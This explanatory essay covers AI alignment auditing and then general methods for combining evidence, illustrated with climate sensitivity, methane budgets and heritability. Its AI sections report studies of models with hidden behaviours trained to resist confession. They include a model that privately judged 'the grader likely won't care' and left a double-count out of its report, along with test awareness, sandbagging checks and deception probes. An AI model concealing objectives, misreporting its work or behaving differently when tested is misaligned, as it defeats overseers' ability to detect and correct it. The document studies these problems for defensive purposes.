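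In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran such audits on a larger scale by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. They built 56 models from 14 hidden behaviours and four training methods. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, a behavioural one that uses a second language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used the model's internals helped on the easiest group of models, averaging 46.9% success compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

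Part of the trouble was that the agent used its tools poorly. Some tools pointed it towards problems that weren't there. In other cases a tool produced the right clue, such as features related to programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent didn't work out what it meant. The internal tools did help in some audits. On one model biased against AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though two behavioural tools reached 15 in 16.

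Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a better result for their natural language autoencoders, which AuditBench did not include. In an automated audit of an intentionally misaligned model, agents with these tools outperformed the baselines and could succeed without access to the training data, which removes the main difficulty in interpreting the first auditing game. However, the audit covered only one model, and the method's developers ran it.

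The experiments suggest that access to a model's internals helps, but less than a well-designed behavioural search does, and that it helps least when the model has learned to hide its problem well. The experiments may also make detection look easier than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of the kind they used leaves unusually clear traces inside a model, and that a problem that emerged gradually might not leave such clear traces.

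### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning is behaviour in the sense that anyone with access to it can read it without inspecting activations. It is also part of the mechanism, because the model uses everything it has written so far to compute the next word, so changing the text can change what the model does. The Decoder describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which removing statements about testing from the reasoning made covert misbehaviour more common and adding such statements made it less common.

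Written reasoning isn't a complete record of a model's computation. Much of it happens in the activations between one word and the next, and the model doesn't have to write it down. In one task from Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5, the model had to audit expenses and found that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the natural language autoencoder produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report included the double-counted total but didn't note the overlap.

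The autoencoder's phrase might be wrong, but the behaviour here gives it some support. Anthropic similarly claims that Mythos 5's internals indicate it is aware that some reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Such readings can help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice, which matters for deciding how to correct the behaviour.

Testers can also compare the reasoning with the answer that follows. When Opus 5 continued from an act of sabotage, the UK AI Security Institute found discrepancies in 1.6% of its runs, compared with 15.6% for Mythos 5. This method catches only contradictions, so a model that leaves something out of both its reasoning and its answer will look consistent. Henselmans, Libert and Zwart conclude that the extended reasoning of Claude Opus models doesn't explicitly reveal how they make decisions relevant to alignment. The researchers used only behavioural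 evidence. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 passed a well-known published test of whether models fake good behaviour, but the researchers found significant inconsistencies when they paraphrased the test.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less reliable to monitor. If this continues in later models, developers will lose some of the evidence that is easiest to get about why a model acts as it does. They will then need tools that read activations to replace that evidence, or at least to help them judge how far to trust it.

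### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubts

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and warned that models might become extremely powerful before such a scan exists. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

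In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that current methods capture only part of what a network computes, and that researchers have no way to know that the rest is harmless. He did not think behavioural testing would be reliable either. He therefore recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, each of which might catch what the others miss.

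The two agree that the research is worth doing but disagree about whether it can ever justify saying that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu explain that behavioural tests can't justify this, because a model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same results as a model without one. Internal evidence could in principle distinguish the two models, but they don't consider interpretability mature enough to do this yet. They also describe a shift at DeepMind from reverse-engineering whole networks towards simpler tools for specific tasks.

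Those simpler tools can be very accurate under test conditions. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would contain 100 deceptive ones, and the probe would flag at most 99 of them, along with about 10,000 honest ones. The probe would be accurate enough for choosing which responses to investigate, but at most about 1% of the responses it flagged would be deceptive.

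Developments since 2025 mostly support Nanda's position. Natural language autoencoders and the work of Gurnee and colleagues have revealed things that behavioural tests missed, as Amodei hoped, but these findings show only that something is present. None of the blind audits comes close to showing that investigators could certify that something is absent. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat interpretability as one method among many and list false confidence from a partial understanding among its risks.

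### How much weight internal evidence carries

Anthropic publishes more evidence from model internals than most developers, so its system cards are a good place to see how that evidence is used. For Claude Opus 5, it concluded that the risk of seriously harmful misaligned actions was "very low", but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. In that part of the card, Anthropic gives mainly behavioural reasons and cites no results from the model's internals. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than an existing model, it did well in alignment tests, monitoring found no sabotage or strategic deception, and it was not especially good at covert action.

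The internal results appear later, in a section on how far to trust the alignment assessment. Anthropic ran the autoencoder mostly on transcripts from an early snapshot of the model, and only on ones that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. This is a sensible way to find explanations for bad behaviour, but it can't show how common a hidden motive is, and it would miss one that never led to a flagged transcript. The check for sandbagging used no internal evidence. An AI grader read 850 transcripts and picked out 18 for a closer look, and in 16 of those the model had found a way to cheat and decided against it.

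Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 showed elevated test awareness, but thinks this is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. Its main defence is to make the tests more realistic by using real code and material from real sessions. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 similarly treats test awareness as one possible way for a model to undermine the alignment assessment. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic conceded in its later Risk Report that models might recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

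A worrying result from inside the model could therefore lead Anthropic to doubt a good behavioural score, but a reassuring one does little to lower its estimate of the risk. This seems right, because the tools often missed planted problems in AuditBench.

Anthropic relies on model internals much more directly when it blocks misuse. A probe on Opus 5's activations monitors all traffic for signs of a cyberattack. When the probe flags a conversation, a separate model helps decide whether to block it. A false alarm only triggers a second check, so the probe can be useful without being reliable enough to support a claim that the model is safe.

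## How are the two kinds of evidence combined into one estimate?

Anthropic weighed its behavioural and internal evidence about Claude Opus 5 by judgement. Bayes' rule is an explicit way to do the same job. We start with the odds we would give a hypothesis before seeing the evidence (the prior odds) and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2

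A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is hiding an ability, which is odds of 1 to 19. A little training on correct answers then greatly improves the model's score. This happens with 80% of models that hide an ability and 10% of models that don't, so the likelihood ratio is 8. A probe also raises an alarm, which happens with 60% of models that hide an ability and 20% of models that don't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the original odds by both ratios gives 24 to 19, or a 56% chance. The training result alone would have given 30%, and the probe alone 14%.

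We can multiply the ratios like this only if the two results are independent given the hypothesis. Among models that hide an ability, the probe must be equally likely to raise an alarm whatever the training result, and the same must hold among models that don't. Suppose instead that one harmless quirk causes all the training test's false alarms and always sets off the probe too. Once the training test has flagged a model, an alarm from the probe is then no further evidence of hiding, and the chance that the model is hiding an ability is at most 30% instead of 56%.

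### When two estimates share an error

Many estimates are quantities rather than yes-or-no answers. Suppose an estimate based on the total is 10, with a standard error (the typical size of its error) of 2, and an estimate based on the parts is 14, with a standard error of 4. If the errors are unrelated, the best weights are proportional to 1/2² and 1/4², or 80% and 20%:

estimate = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8

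standard error = 1 / √(1/2² + 1/4²) = 1.8

So the parts-based estimate helps a little, even though it is much less precise. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the best weight for the second estimate is

w₂ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the top line is 4 − 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 0. The second estimate gets no weight, the answer stays at 10 and the standard error stays at 2. An analyst who overlooks the correlation and keeps the 80–20 weights will report an error of 1.8 when it is really 2.1, which is worse than using the first estimate alone.

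Calibration can easily produce a correlation like this. Suppose researchers adjust a parts-based model until it reproduces the total on some benchmark. Any error in the total then passes into the parts-based estimate, which also has errors of its own. If those additional errors have a standard error of about 3.5, the parts-based estimate has a standard error of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the total. It is then the total with noise added, so it provides no new information.

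Shared data have a similar effect. The two pump estimates, for example, rest on the same incident reports. If an AI model saw a benchmark's questions during training, both its overall score and a skill profile calculated from that benchmark will be too high.

Above a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the second estimate is negative. At 0.8, the combined estimate is 8.7, lower than both original estimates. This makes sense because the shared error affects the second estimate more strongly, so if the second is higher than the first, both are probably too high. But using a negative weight requires knowing the correlation quite precisely, so it is usually safer to drop the second estimate.

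We can't tell from two estimates alone how correlated their errors are. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with thermometers that have a standard error of 2°C. Combining readings from two different kinds of instrument reduces the error to 1.4°C, while reading the same thermometer twice leaves it at 2°C. If the two thermometers come from the same manufacturer, we need to know why they go wrong to work out how much the second reading reduces the error.

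### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation from parts may give a very small risk, but that figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the harm and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose our understanding of a mechanism implies a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that this understanding is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The case where we are right contributes about 0.000001 to the total risk, and the case where we are wrong contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the total is about one in 10,000. Almost all of it comes from the chance that we are wrong, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the estimate.

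The correction matters most for tiny probabilities. If the mechanism had implied a risk of 10%, the total would be 9.9%. When the calculated risk is one in a million, however, almost any other value is higher. This answers an objection that Ord and colleagues consider, that an error in the argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower, which is true in general. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. With a number that small, any realistic chance of a mistake affects the estimate far more than the number does.

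To get a rough idea of how often scientific arguments fail, Ord and colleagues look at retractions. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals do. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues also suggest estimating separately the chances of an error in the theory, the model and the calculation:

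P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years. His theory failed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

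These error rates are large compared with the risks that some safety studies report. Before an American particle collider began operating, physicists put the risk that it would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it.

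However, when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A catastrophe can still be unlikely when the argument is flawed, and the hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument fails. In the example above, changing that number from 1% to 1 in 10,000 lowers the total from about 100 in a million to 2 in a million. The formula shows that we can't take a calculated figure of one in a million as the risk, but it doesn't establish the actual risk.

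Aggregate evidence can sometimes provide the failure rate to use if a mechanistic model is incomplete. The fault trees gave a failure rate of 1 in 29,000 for the pump system, and the count of failures gave 1 in 2,200. If we assume, for illustration, a 5% chance that the fault trees leave out something important, and use the count's figure in that case, the combined rate is about 1 in 18,000. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be no comparable figure to use.

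A second argument also helps, provided it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider has three arguments about black holes. Several physical theories imply that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. Black holes that didn't evaporate could be dangerous only if they could shed their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. If they could also shed their charge, cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes and destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The first two arguments are mechanistic, while the third relies heavily on the observed survival of stars.

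In the one-in-a-million example, a second independent argument with a 1% chance of failing would reduce the chance that both fail to 1 in 10,000, and the total risk to about two in a million. But even a 0.1% chance of a flaw shared by both arguments, like the common-cause failure of the pumps, would add ten in a million.

### Three lines of evidence about the climate

Climate scientists have combined mechanistic and aggregate evidence on a much larger scale. Climate sensitivity is the long-term warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A 1979 report put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave that range in 2013. Sherwood and colleagues narrowed the range by combining evidence from feedback processes, the historical record and past climates.

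The process evidence is mechanistic. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4.0 watts per square metre, and the Earth warms until it sends that much more energy into space. A warmer planet radiates more, but feedbacks reduce the effect. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and changes in clouds alter how much sunlight the Earth reflects. Sherwood and colleagues estimated each feedback separately, added them up, and estimated that the Earth loses an extra 1.30 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a standard error of 0.44.

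climate sensitivity = 4.0 / 1.30 = 3.1°C

Changing the 1.30 by one standard error in either direction gives 2.3°C or 4.7°C. The range extends further upwards than downwards because the uncertain number is in the denominator, which is one reason high sensitivities are hard to rule out.

The historical evidence is aggregate, and compares the warming since the nineteenth century with the change in the Earth's energy balance that caused it. Interpreting it still requires a model, because the oceans have not warmed in the geographical pattern that scientists expect in the long run, and the pattern affects clouds. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, show that the correction Sherwood and colleagues used for this pattern lowers the best-fitting energy loss per degree from 1.53 to 1.0, which raises the implied sensitivity from 2.6°C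 to 4.0°C.

The evidence from past climates is aggregate too. At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the world was roughly 5°C colder, and ice sheets, lower greenhouse gas levels and dust had reduced the energy it absorbed by about 8.4 watts per square metre. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds 4.0 watts per square metre, so scaling the ice age cooling to that amount gives a sensitivity of 2.4°C, if feedbacks worked the same way in a colder world. Evidence from a warm period about three million years ago points to about 3.2°C.

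Sherwood and colleagues then multiplied the three lines together. For each possible strength of the feedbacks, λ, they calculated roughly

P(λ | all evidence) ∝ P(λ | processes) × P(historical record | λ) × P(past climates | λ)

The mechanistic evidence replaces the prior beliefs about climate sensitivity used in many earlier studies, and the aggregate evidence then updates the estimate. The result was a median of 3.1°C, with a 66% range of 2.6°C to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3°C to 4.7°C.

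Separate lines of evidence don't need to give the same range, and several weak constraints can combine into a fairly strong one. If one line of evidence showed that climate sensitivity was above 3°C and another that it was between 0°C and 4°C, together they would imply a value between 3°C and 4°C.

### How robust is the climate range?

Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors that could affect more than one line of evidence. All three lines use computer models of the climate in some way, and the models' developers knew how much the world had warmed. Some shared errors would push two lines in opposite directions and so partly cancel out. But the most worrying one they found would make both the process evidence and the historical evidence overestimate sensitivity. This would happen if the recent pattern of ocean warming is a lasting response to carbon dioxide.

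They tested this on those two lines alone. Allowing for the shared error widened the 90% range from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. The effect is small because, under their assumptions, most of the error in each line is specific to that line, so the correlation is only about 0.18. In the earlier example, where the correlation was 0.5, all of the first estimate's error was shared.

They also recalculated the result without some of the evidence and with different statistical assumptions:

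| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without process evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without past cold periods | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without past warm periods | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| Without any past climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| Higher chance of surprising values | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–4.9 |
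| Different prior | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| Different prior, without process evidence | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

Removing all the evidence from past climates raised the top of the 66% range most, to 4.6°C. Changing the prior raised it to 4.5°C, more than removing either of the other two lines of evidence did. The baseline prior treats all feedback strengths as equally likely, while the alternative treats all sensitivities up to 20°C as equally likely. These priors are very different, even though they sound equally neutral. A sensitivity between 2°C and 4°C corresponds to an energy loss between 1 and 2 watts per degree, and one between 4°C and 8°C to a loss between 0.5 and 1. The baseline prior therefore makes the lower sensitivity band twice as likely as the upper one, while the alternative makes it half as likely.

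The choice of prior matters most when the process evidence is missing, because the historical record and past climates can't firmly rule out high sensitivities. The upper limit then depends heavily on the analyst's initial assumptions. Sherwood and colleagues considered it implausible that scientists would have to discard all the process evidence. From the tests they considered plausible, they concluded that the 66% range should stay within 2.3°C to 4.5°C.

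In 2021 the IPCC raised the lower end of its likely range from 1.5°C to 2.5°C, partly because of this work. The spread among climate models had grown in the meantime. Sherwood and colleagues report sensitivities from 1.8°C to 5.6°C in the newest models, compared with 2.1°C to 4.7°C in the previous generation. *A network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* also attributes the narrower IPCC range to the combination of evidence rather than to agreement among models.

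### The same equations with different inputs

A 2022 recalculation used essentially the same equations but produced a much lower estimate, with a median of 2.16°C and a 66% range of 1.75°C to 2.7°C, which barely overlaps with the original range.

The recalculation changed both the statistics and the inputs. Its author thought researchers shouldn't choose the prior themselves, so he calculated one from how informative the data were expected to be. He also argued that Sherwood and colleagues had underestimated how well high sensitivities fitted some of the evidence. With the original inputs, these statistical changes raised the estimate slightly, so the lower result came from the changed inputs.

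The inputs account for the difference. The author used more recent evidence that low clouds amplify warming less than Sherwood and colleagues had assumed. He also lowered the figure for the energy that carbon dioxide traps from 4.0 watts to about 3.4. Climate scientists define this version of sensitivity by fitting a straight line to climate model results for the 150 years after a sudden increase in the gas. Because the feedbacks change over that period in most models, the line starts about 14% below the energy the gas really traps, and he argued that the calculation should use the line's starting point. For the process evidence, this change alone lowers the central estimate from 3.1°C to 2.6°C. Another change reduced the estimates from past climates by about 7%.

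Sherwood and colleagues tested their estimate by removing lines of evidence one at a time and by varying the prior. None of these tests revised many inputs at once in a way that lowered the result, so their range of 2.3°C to 4.5°C doesn't cover this kind of disagreement. They acknowledged that they had carried forward only one version of each line of evidence, and suggested that later studies try several.

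It would be a mistake to simply replace the old range with the new one. The recalculation reflects one person's choices, and others might revise the same inputs differently. Some later work does support lower values. Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the original assessment, concede that its correction for the pattern of ocean warming may have been overconfident and too high. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, argue that the geographical pattern of ice-age cooling also lowers the estimate. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, reach the conclusion in their title. But a different reconstruction of the ice age, which Marvel and Webb use as an example, gives a 90% range of 2.6°C to 4.7°C from that period alone, compared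 with 1.2°C to 3.7°C using the original assessment's data in the same simple model. (They warn that this reconstruction may be too cold and too confident.)

### When the lines of evidence conflict

Multiplication can produce a precise answer even when the evidence conflicts. If the parts-based estimate in our earlier example had been 30 instead of 14, the combined estimate would be 14, still with a standard error of 1.8. Yet the two original estimates would be 20 apart, when a gap of about 4.5 would be typical given their standard errors. One of the standard errors is probably much too small, or the two methods are measuring different things.

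Marvel and Webb call this the Twin Peaks problem, after the two separate peaks on the graph. They suggest adding the possible reason for the disagreement to the model, such as feedbacks having a different strength in the ice age. With the assessment's data, the combined evidence was 1.33 times as likely under a model that allowed for this as under one that didn't. With the other ice-age reconstruction, the figure was 0.93. Neither figure is strong evidence for one model over the other. If we first thought the two models equally likely, we would now give the more flexible one a 57% chance in the first case and 48% in the second. Marvel and Webb therefore recommend averaging the models' results, with more weight on the models that fit better.

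If nobody can identify the reason for the disagreement, a random-effects model is a more general way to allow for it. The model assumes that each study has some unknown error of its own in addition to its reported error. It estimates the size of this extra error, τ, partly from how widely the studies disagree, and adds τ² to the square of every standard error. For the estimates of 10 and 30, a standard method gives a τ of about 14, and the combined estimate becomes about 20, with a standard error of about 10. That isn't very useful, but it reflects the disagreement much better than 14 ± 1.8 does.

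Marvel and Webb combined published estimates of how much colder the ice age was. If every study measured the same thing with no extra error, the 90% range would be 4.5°C to 4.8°C. Allowing for extra error changed it to 4.8°C to 5.9°C. The range widened, and its centre also rose because the studies that reported very small errors no longer dominated the result.

### When to average and when to multiply

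People often combine forecasts by averaging them, which can give a very different answer from multiplying likelihoods. Suppose two forecasters both start by giving an event a 5% chance, and each raises this to 20% after studying some evidence. The average is 20%. But if they studied independent evidence, each found a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and the combined odds are

(1/19) × 4.75 × 4.75 = 1.19

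which is a 54% chance. If they had both read the same report, the second forecast would add nothing, and 20% would be right.

Combining the evidence also requires multiplying the likelihood ratios rather than the forecasts themselves. Each forecast of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%. That is barely higher than the starting probability, even though both pieces of evidence favour the event. The result is too low because each forecast already includes the low prior, so multiplying them counts the prior twice.

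We multiply the probability distributions when they come from separate pieces of evidence about the same quantity and we trust each piece within its stated error, because the true value then has to fit all of them. We average the distributions when at most one of them is right, as with two rival models, or when they come from experts who have seen much the same evidence but judge it differently. In the earlier example, the estimates of 10 and 14 combine to 10.8 ± 1.8 if both are sound measurements with independent errors. If exactly one of the methods is valid and we have no idea which, averaging the two distributions gives 12 ± 3.7.

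The model-error formula averages the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it isn't, weighting each by how likely that case is. Murray and colleagues also averaged, in effect, by having their simulation of cyberattacks pick one expert at random for each run.

A large assessment may need to combine the views of several experts as well as the evidence. Marvel and Webb propose that each expert state a prior before seeing the combined evidence. The organisers would then update every prior with the same evidence and average the results. The experts start with equal weights, which then change depending on how well each prior predicted the evidence. In one of their examples, one of two experts is almost certain of a feedback strength that fits the data badly. The evidence hardly changes that expert's mind, but it reduces the expert's weight so much that the average is almost the same as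 the other expert's answer.

In practice, forecasters have usually seen some of the same evidence but not all of it. Someone combining the two forecasts of 20% could then calculate the result twice, first assuming the forecasters saw all the same evidence, which gives 20%, and then assuming they saw none of the same evidence, which gives 54%. The gap shows how much the combined estimate could change after finding out what the forecasters had read.

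## What do scientists do when the total and the sum of the parts disagree?

When two estimates conflict and nobody knows why, widening the combined range is honest but doesn't help anyone find the mistake. Scientists who can measure both a total and its parts can also add up the parts, compare the sum with the total, and look for the cause of any difference. This check is called budget closure, and a budget closes when the sum and the total agree within their uncertainties.

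Comparing a total with the sum of its parts only works if researchers can measure the parts separately and the parts add up, which is harder to arrange for an AI model. Researchers in atmospheric science, genetics and particle physics have worked for many years on gaps between the two, and some of those gaps have mostly closed.

### Methane in the atmosphere

Methane is the second most important greenhouse gas that humans influence, after carbon dioxide. Scientists can estimate how much of it the world emits from the air itself. Emissions add methane to the atmosphere and chemical reactions remove it, so

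emissions = increase in the atmosphere + amount removed

*Global Methane Budget 2000–2020* (Saunois, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) uses this top-down method to estimate emissions of 575 million tonnes a year for 2010 to 2019. About 554 million tonnes were removed from the air each year, and the other 21 million stayed there. The method also gives some information about where the methane came from, because an atmospheric inversion uses a computer model of the winds to work backwards from measurements at many places to the emissions that best explain them.

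The bottom-up method adds up emissions from each source. Inventories cover cattle, rice fields, landfills and leaking gas wells, and process models simulate the microbes that make methane in wetlands. The sum is 669 million tonnes, 94 million (16%) more than the top-down total. The gap was 167 million tonnes in the 2016 edition of the budget and 156 million in the 2020 edition.

The figures for each group of sources show where the gap is (in millions of tonnes a year, with the last group found by subtraction):

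| Source | Top-down | Bottom-up | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agriculture and waste | 228 | 211 | −17 |
| Fossil fuels | 115 | 120 | +5 |
| Burning of biomass and biofuels | 27 | 28 | +1 |
| Natural sources | 205 | 310 | +105 |
| Total | 575 | 669 | +94 |

The two methods roughly agree about human sources, so the gap comes from natural ones, mostly wetlands, lakes and rivers. But the top-down estimates are not fully independent of the bottom-up ones. *Machine-learning-based estimates of global natural vegetated wetland methane emissions (2000–2025)* (Li, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) explains that an inversion starts from a prior estimate of emissions and adjusts it to fit the measurements. For wetlands, the prior was the average of the process models, so where measurements are sparse, as in much of the tropics, an inversion may partly repeat that average.

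Much of the improvement since 2020 came from inland waters, where Saunois and colleagues had better counts of emissions from lakes, ponds, reservoirs and rivers and removed some double counting. If one team maps wetlands and another maps lakes, a shallow pond full of reeds can end up in both totals. Saunois and colleagues estimate that about 23 million tonnes may still be double-counted. Removing all of it would reduce the gap to about 71 million tonnes.

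The ranges of the two estimates overlap for the first time, but this is a weak form of closure because the bottom-up range, 512 to 849 million tonnes, is so wide that it would overlap with many different totals.

The top-down range of 553 to 586 million tonnes, by contrast, is probably too narrow, because it greatly understates the uncertainty in how much methane is removed. Hydroxyl radicals remove most of the methane, but they last about a second and vary so much from place to place that nobody can measure their global amount directly. Estimates of the uncertainty in this removal range from about 10% to 20%, or very roughly 55 to 110 million tonnes a year, which is comparable to the whole gap. The inversions agree so closely partly because most of them use the same map of hydroxyl, which means they are not fully independent checks on one another.

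Chemistry models give a total removal of 633 million tonnes instead of 554 million. If they were right, the top-down estimate of emissions would be 633 + 21 = 654 million tonnes, and the gap would almost disappear without any change to the wetland figures. The range around 633 runs from 507 to 796, so this is only a possibility, but it means we can't assume the error is in the parts rather than the top-down total.

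### What the methane surge showed

In the early 2020s, atmospheric methane rose faster than ever recorded. Boston College's *Explaining a global methane spike* summarises a study of the causes, published in *Science*. The growth rate peaked at nearly 18 parts per billion in 2021, 84% higher than in 2019. A temporary drop in hydroxyl, which breaks down methane in the air, explains about 80% to 85% of the year-to-year variation in growth. Pandemic lockdowns contributed to the drop by reducing nitrogen oxide pollution, which helps keep hydroxyl levels up.

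A small change in removal can have an effect this large because removal and emissions nearly cancel. The growth rate rose by about 8 parts per billion between 2019 and 2021, or about 22 million tonnes of methane. A 4% fall in removal would cause that rise with no change in emissions. Someone who assumed constant removal would have attributed the whole rise to new sources.

Emissions rose too. Unusually wet weather from 2020 to 2023 expanded flooded areas in tropical Africa and Southeast Asia, and microbes there produced more methane. Many widely used process models underestimated both the emissions from wetlands and inland waters during the surge and how much those emissions changed.

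Yet the bottom-up estimate of natural sources appears too high on average, so scaling down every wetland figure until the sum matched the total would make the models worse at predicting a surge. A model can get the average wrong and also respond too weakly to rain, but comparing ten-year totals tests only the average.

Li and colleagues illustrate how such an error can persist. They trained a machine-learning system to reproduce 22 estimates from process models and 13 from inversions, then used recent weather data to extend the estimates to 2025. The resulting average for wetland emissions from 2021 to 2025 was almost exactly the 2000 to 2020 level. This doesn't flatly contradict the *Science* study, since the figure is a five-year average and excludes lakes, rivers and rice fields. But it is weak evidence that wetlands hardly changed, because a system trained to imitate the older models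 probably shares their weak response to flooding.

### Missing heritability

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a trait, such as height, that genetic differences account for in a particular population. Twin studies can estimate it without any DNA measurements. Identical twins share essentially all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. In the simplest method,

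heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If the correlation in height is 0.9 for identical twins and 0.5 for fraternal twins, heritability is 80%, which is about what twin studies find.

Geneticists expected to find DNA variants that added up to this figure. By about 2010 they had linked around 40 variants to height, but together these explained only about 5% of the differences in height. The gap between the two figures became known as missing heritability.

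Much of it turned out to be spread over variants with effects too small to identify one at a time. Researchers can measure their combined effect by comparing pairs of people who are not close relatives. If z is a person's height, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and A is how genetically similar two people are at the measured variants, then

expected value of z₁ × z₂ = heritability × A

If pairs of people who are slightly more similar genetically are also slightly more similar in height, the strength of that relationship gives the heritability captured by the measured variants. In 2010, Jian Yang and colleagues used this idea to show that common variants capture about 45% of the differences in height. The method adds up the variants' effects without identifying which variants matter, so it is less mechanistic than a list of known variants.

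In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Wainschtein and colleagues analyzed whole genomes from 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The genomes included about 40 million variants, many of them too rare for earlier studies to measure. On average across 34 traits, these variants captured about 88% of the heritability estimated from pedigrees, which is based on how similar relatives are. Common variants accounted for 68 percentage points and rare ones for 20. For 15 of the traits, the DNA-based and pedigree-based estimates did not differ significantly.

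This nearly closes the budget for pedigree estimates, which come from relatives in general. But the argument started with twin studies, which often give higher figures. Suppose a twin study puts the heritability of a trait at 70% and a pedigree study puts it at 50%. DNA that captures 88% of the pedigree figure accounts for 44% of the differences between people, which is about 63% of the twin figure.

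Researchers disagree about what explains the rest. Some of it may come from variants that are extremely rare or hard to sequence accurately. Relatives share those variants too, so pedigree estimates already include their effects. If the pedigree estimates are right, unmeasured variants with simple additive effects can explain only the last 12%, and the difference between the pedigree and twin estimates must have another cause.

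One possible explanation is that twin estimates are too high. The formula assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' environments. If being treated more alike added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation in the example, the true heritability would be 70% instead of 80%, because the formula doubles the error. Interactions between genes also raise the twin estimate, because identical twins share every combination of genes and fraternal twins share far fewer. These interactions are real genetic effects, but an additive sum leaves them out.

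People who trust twin studies more can reply that a biobank often measures a trait only once and imprecisely, which lowers both the DNA-based and pedigree-based estimates, so the two still agree. Other errors narrow the gap between twin and DNA-based estimates. If tall people tend to marry tall people, fraternal twins are genetically more alike than the formula assumes, and the twin estimate is too low. DNA-based estimates can be too high if parents' genes influence the home they provide, because a child's variants then predict outcomes they don't cause.

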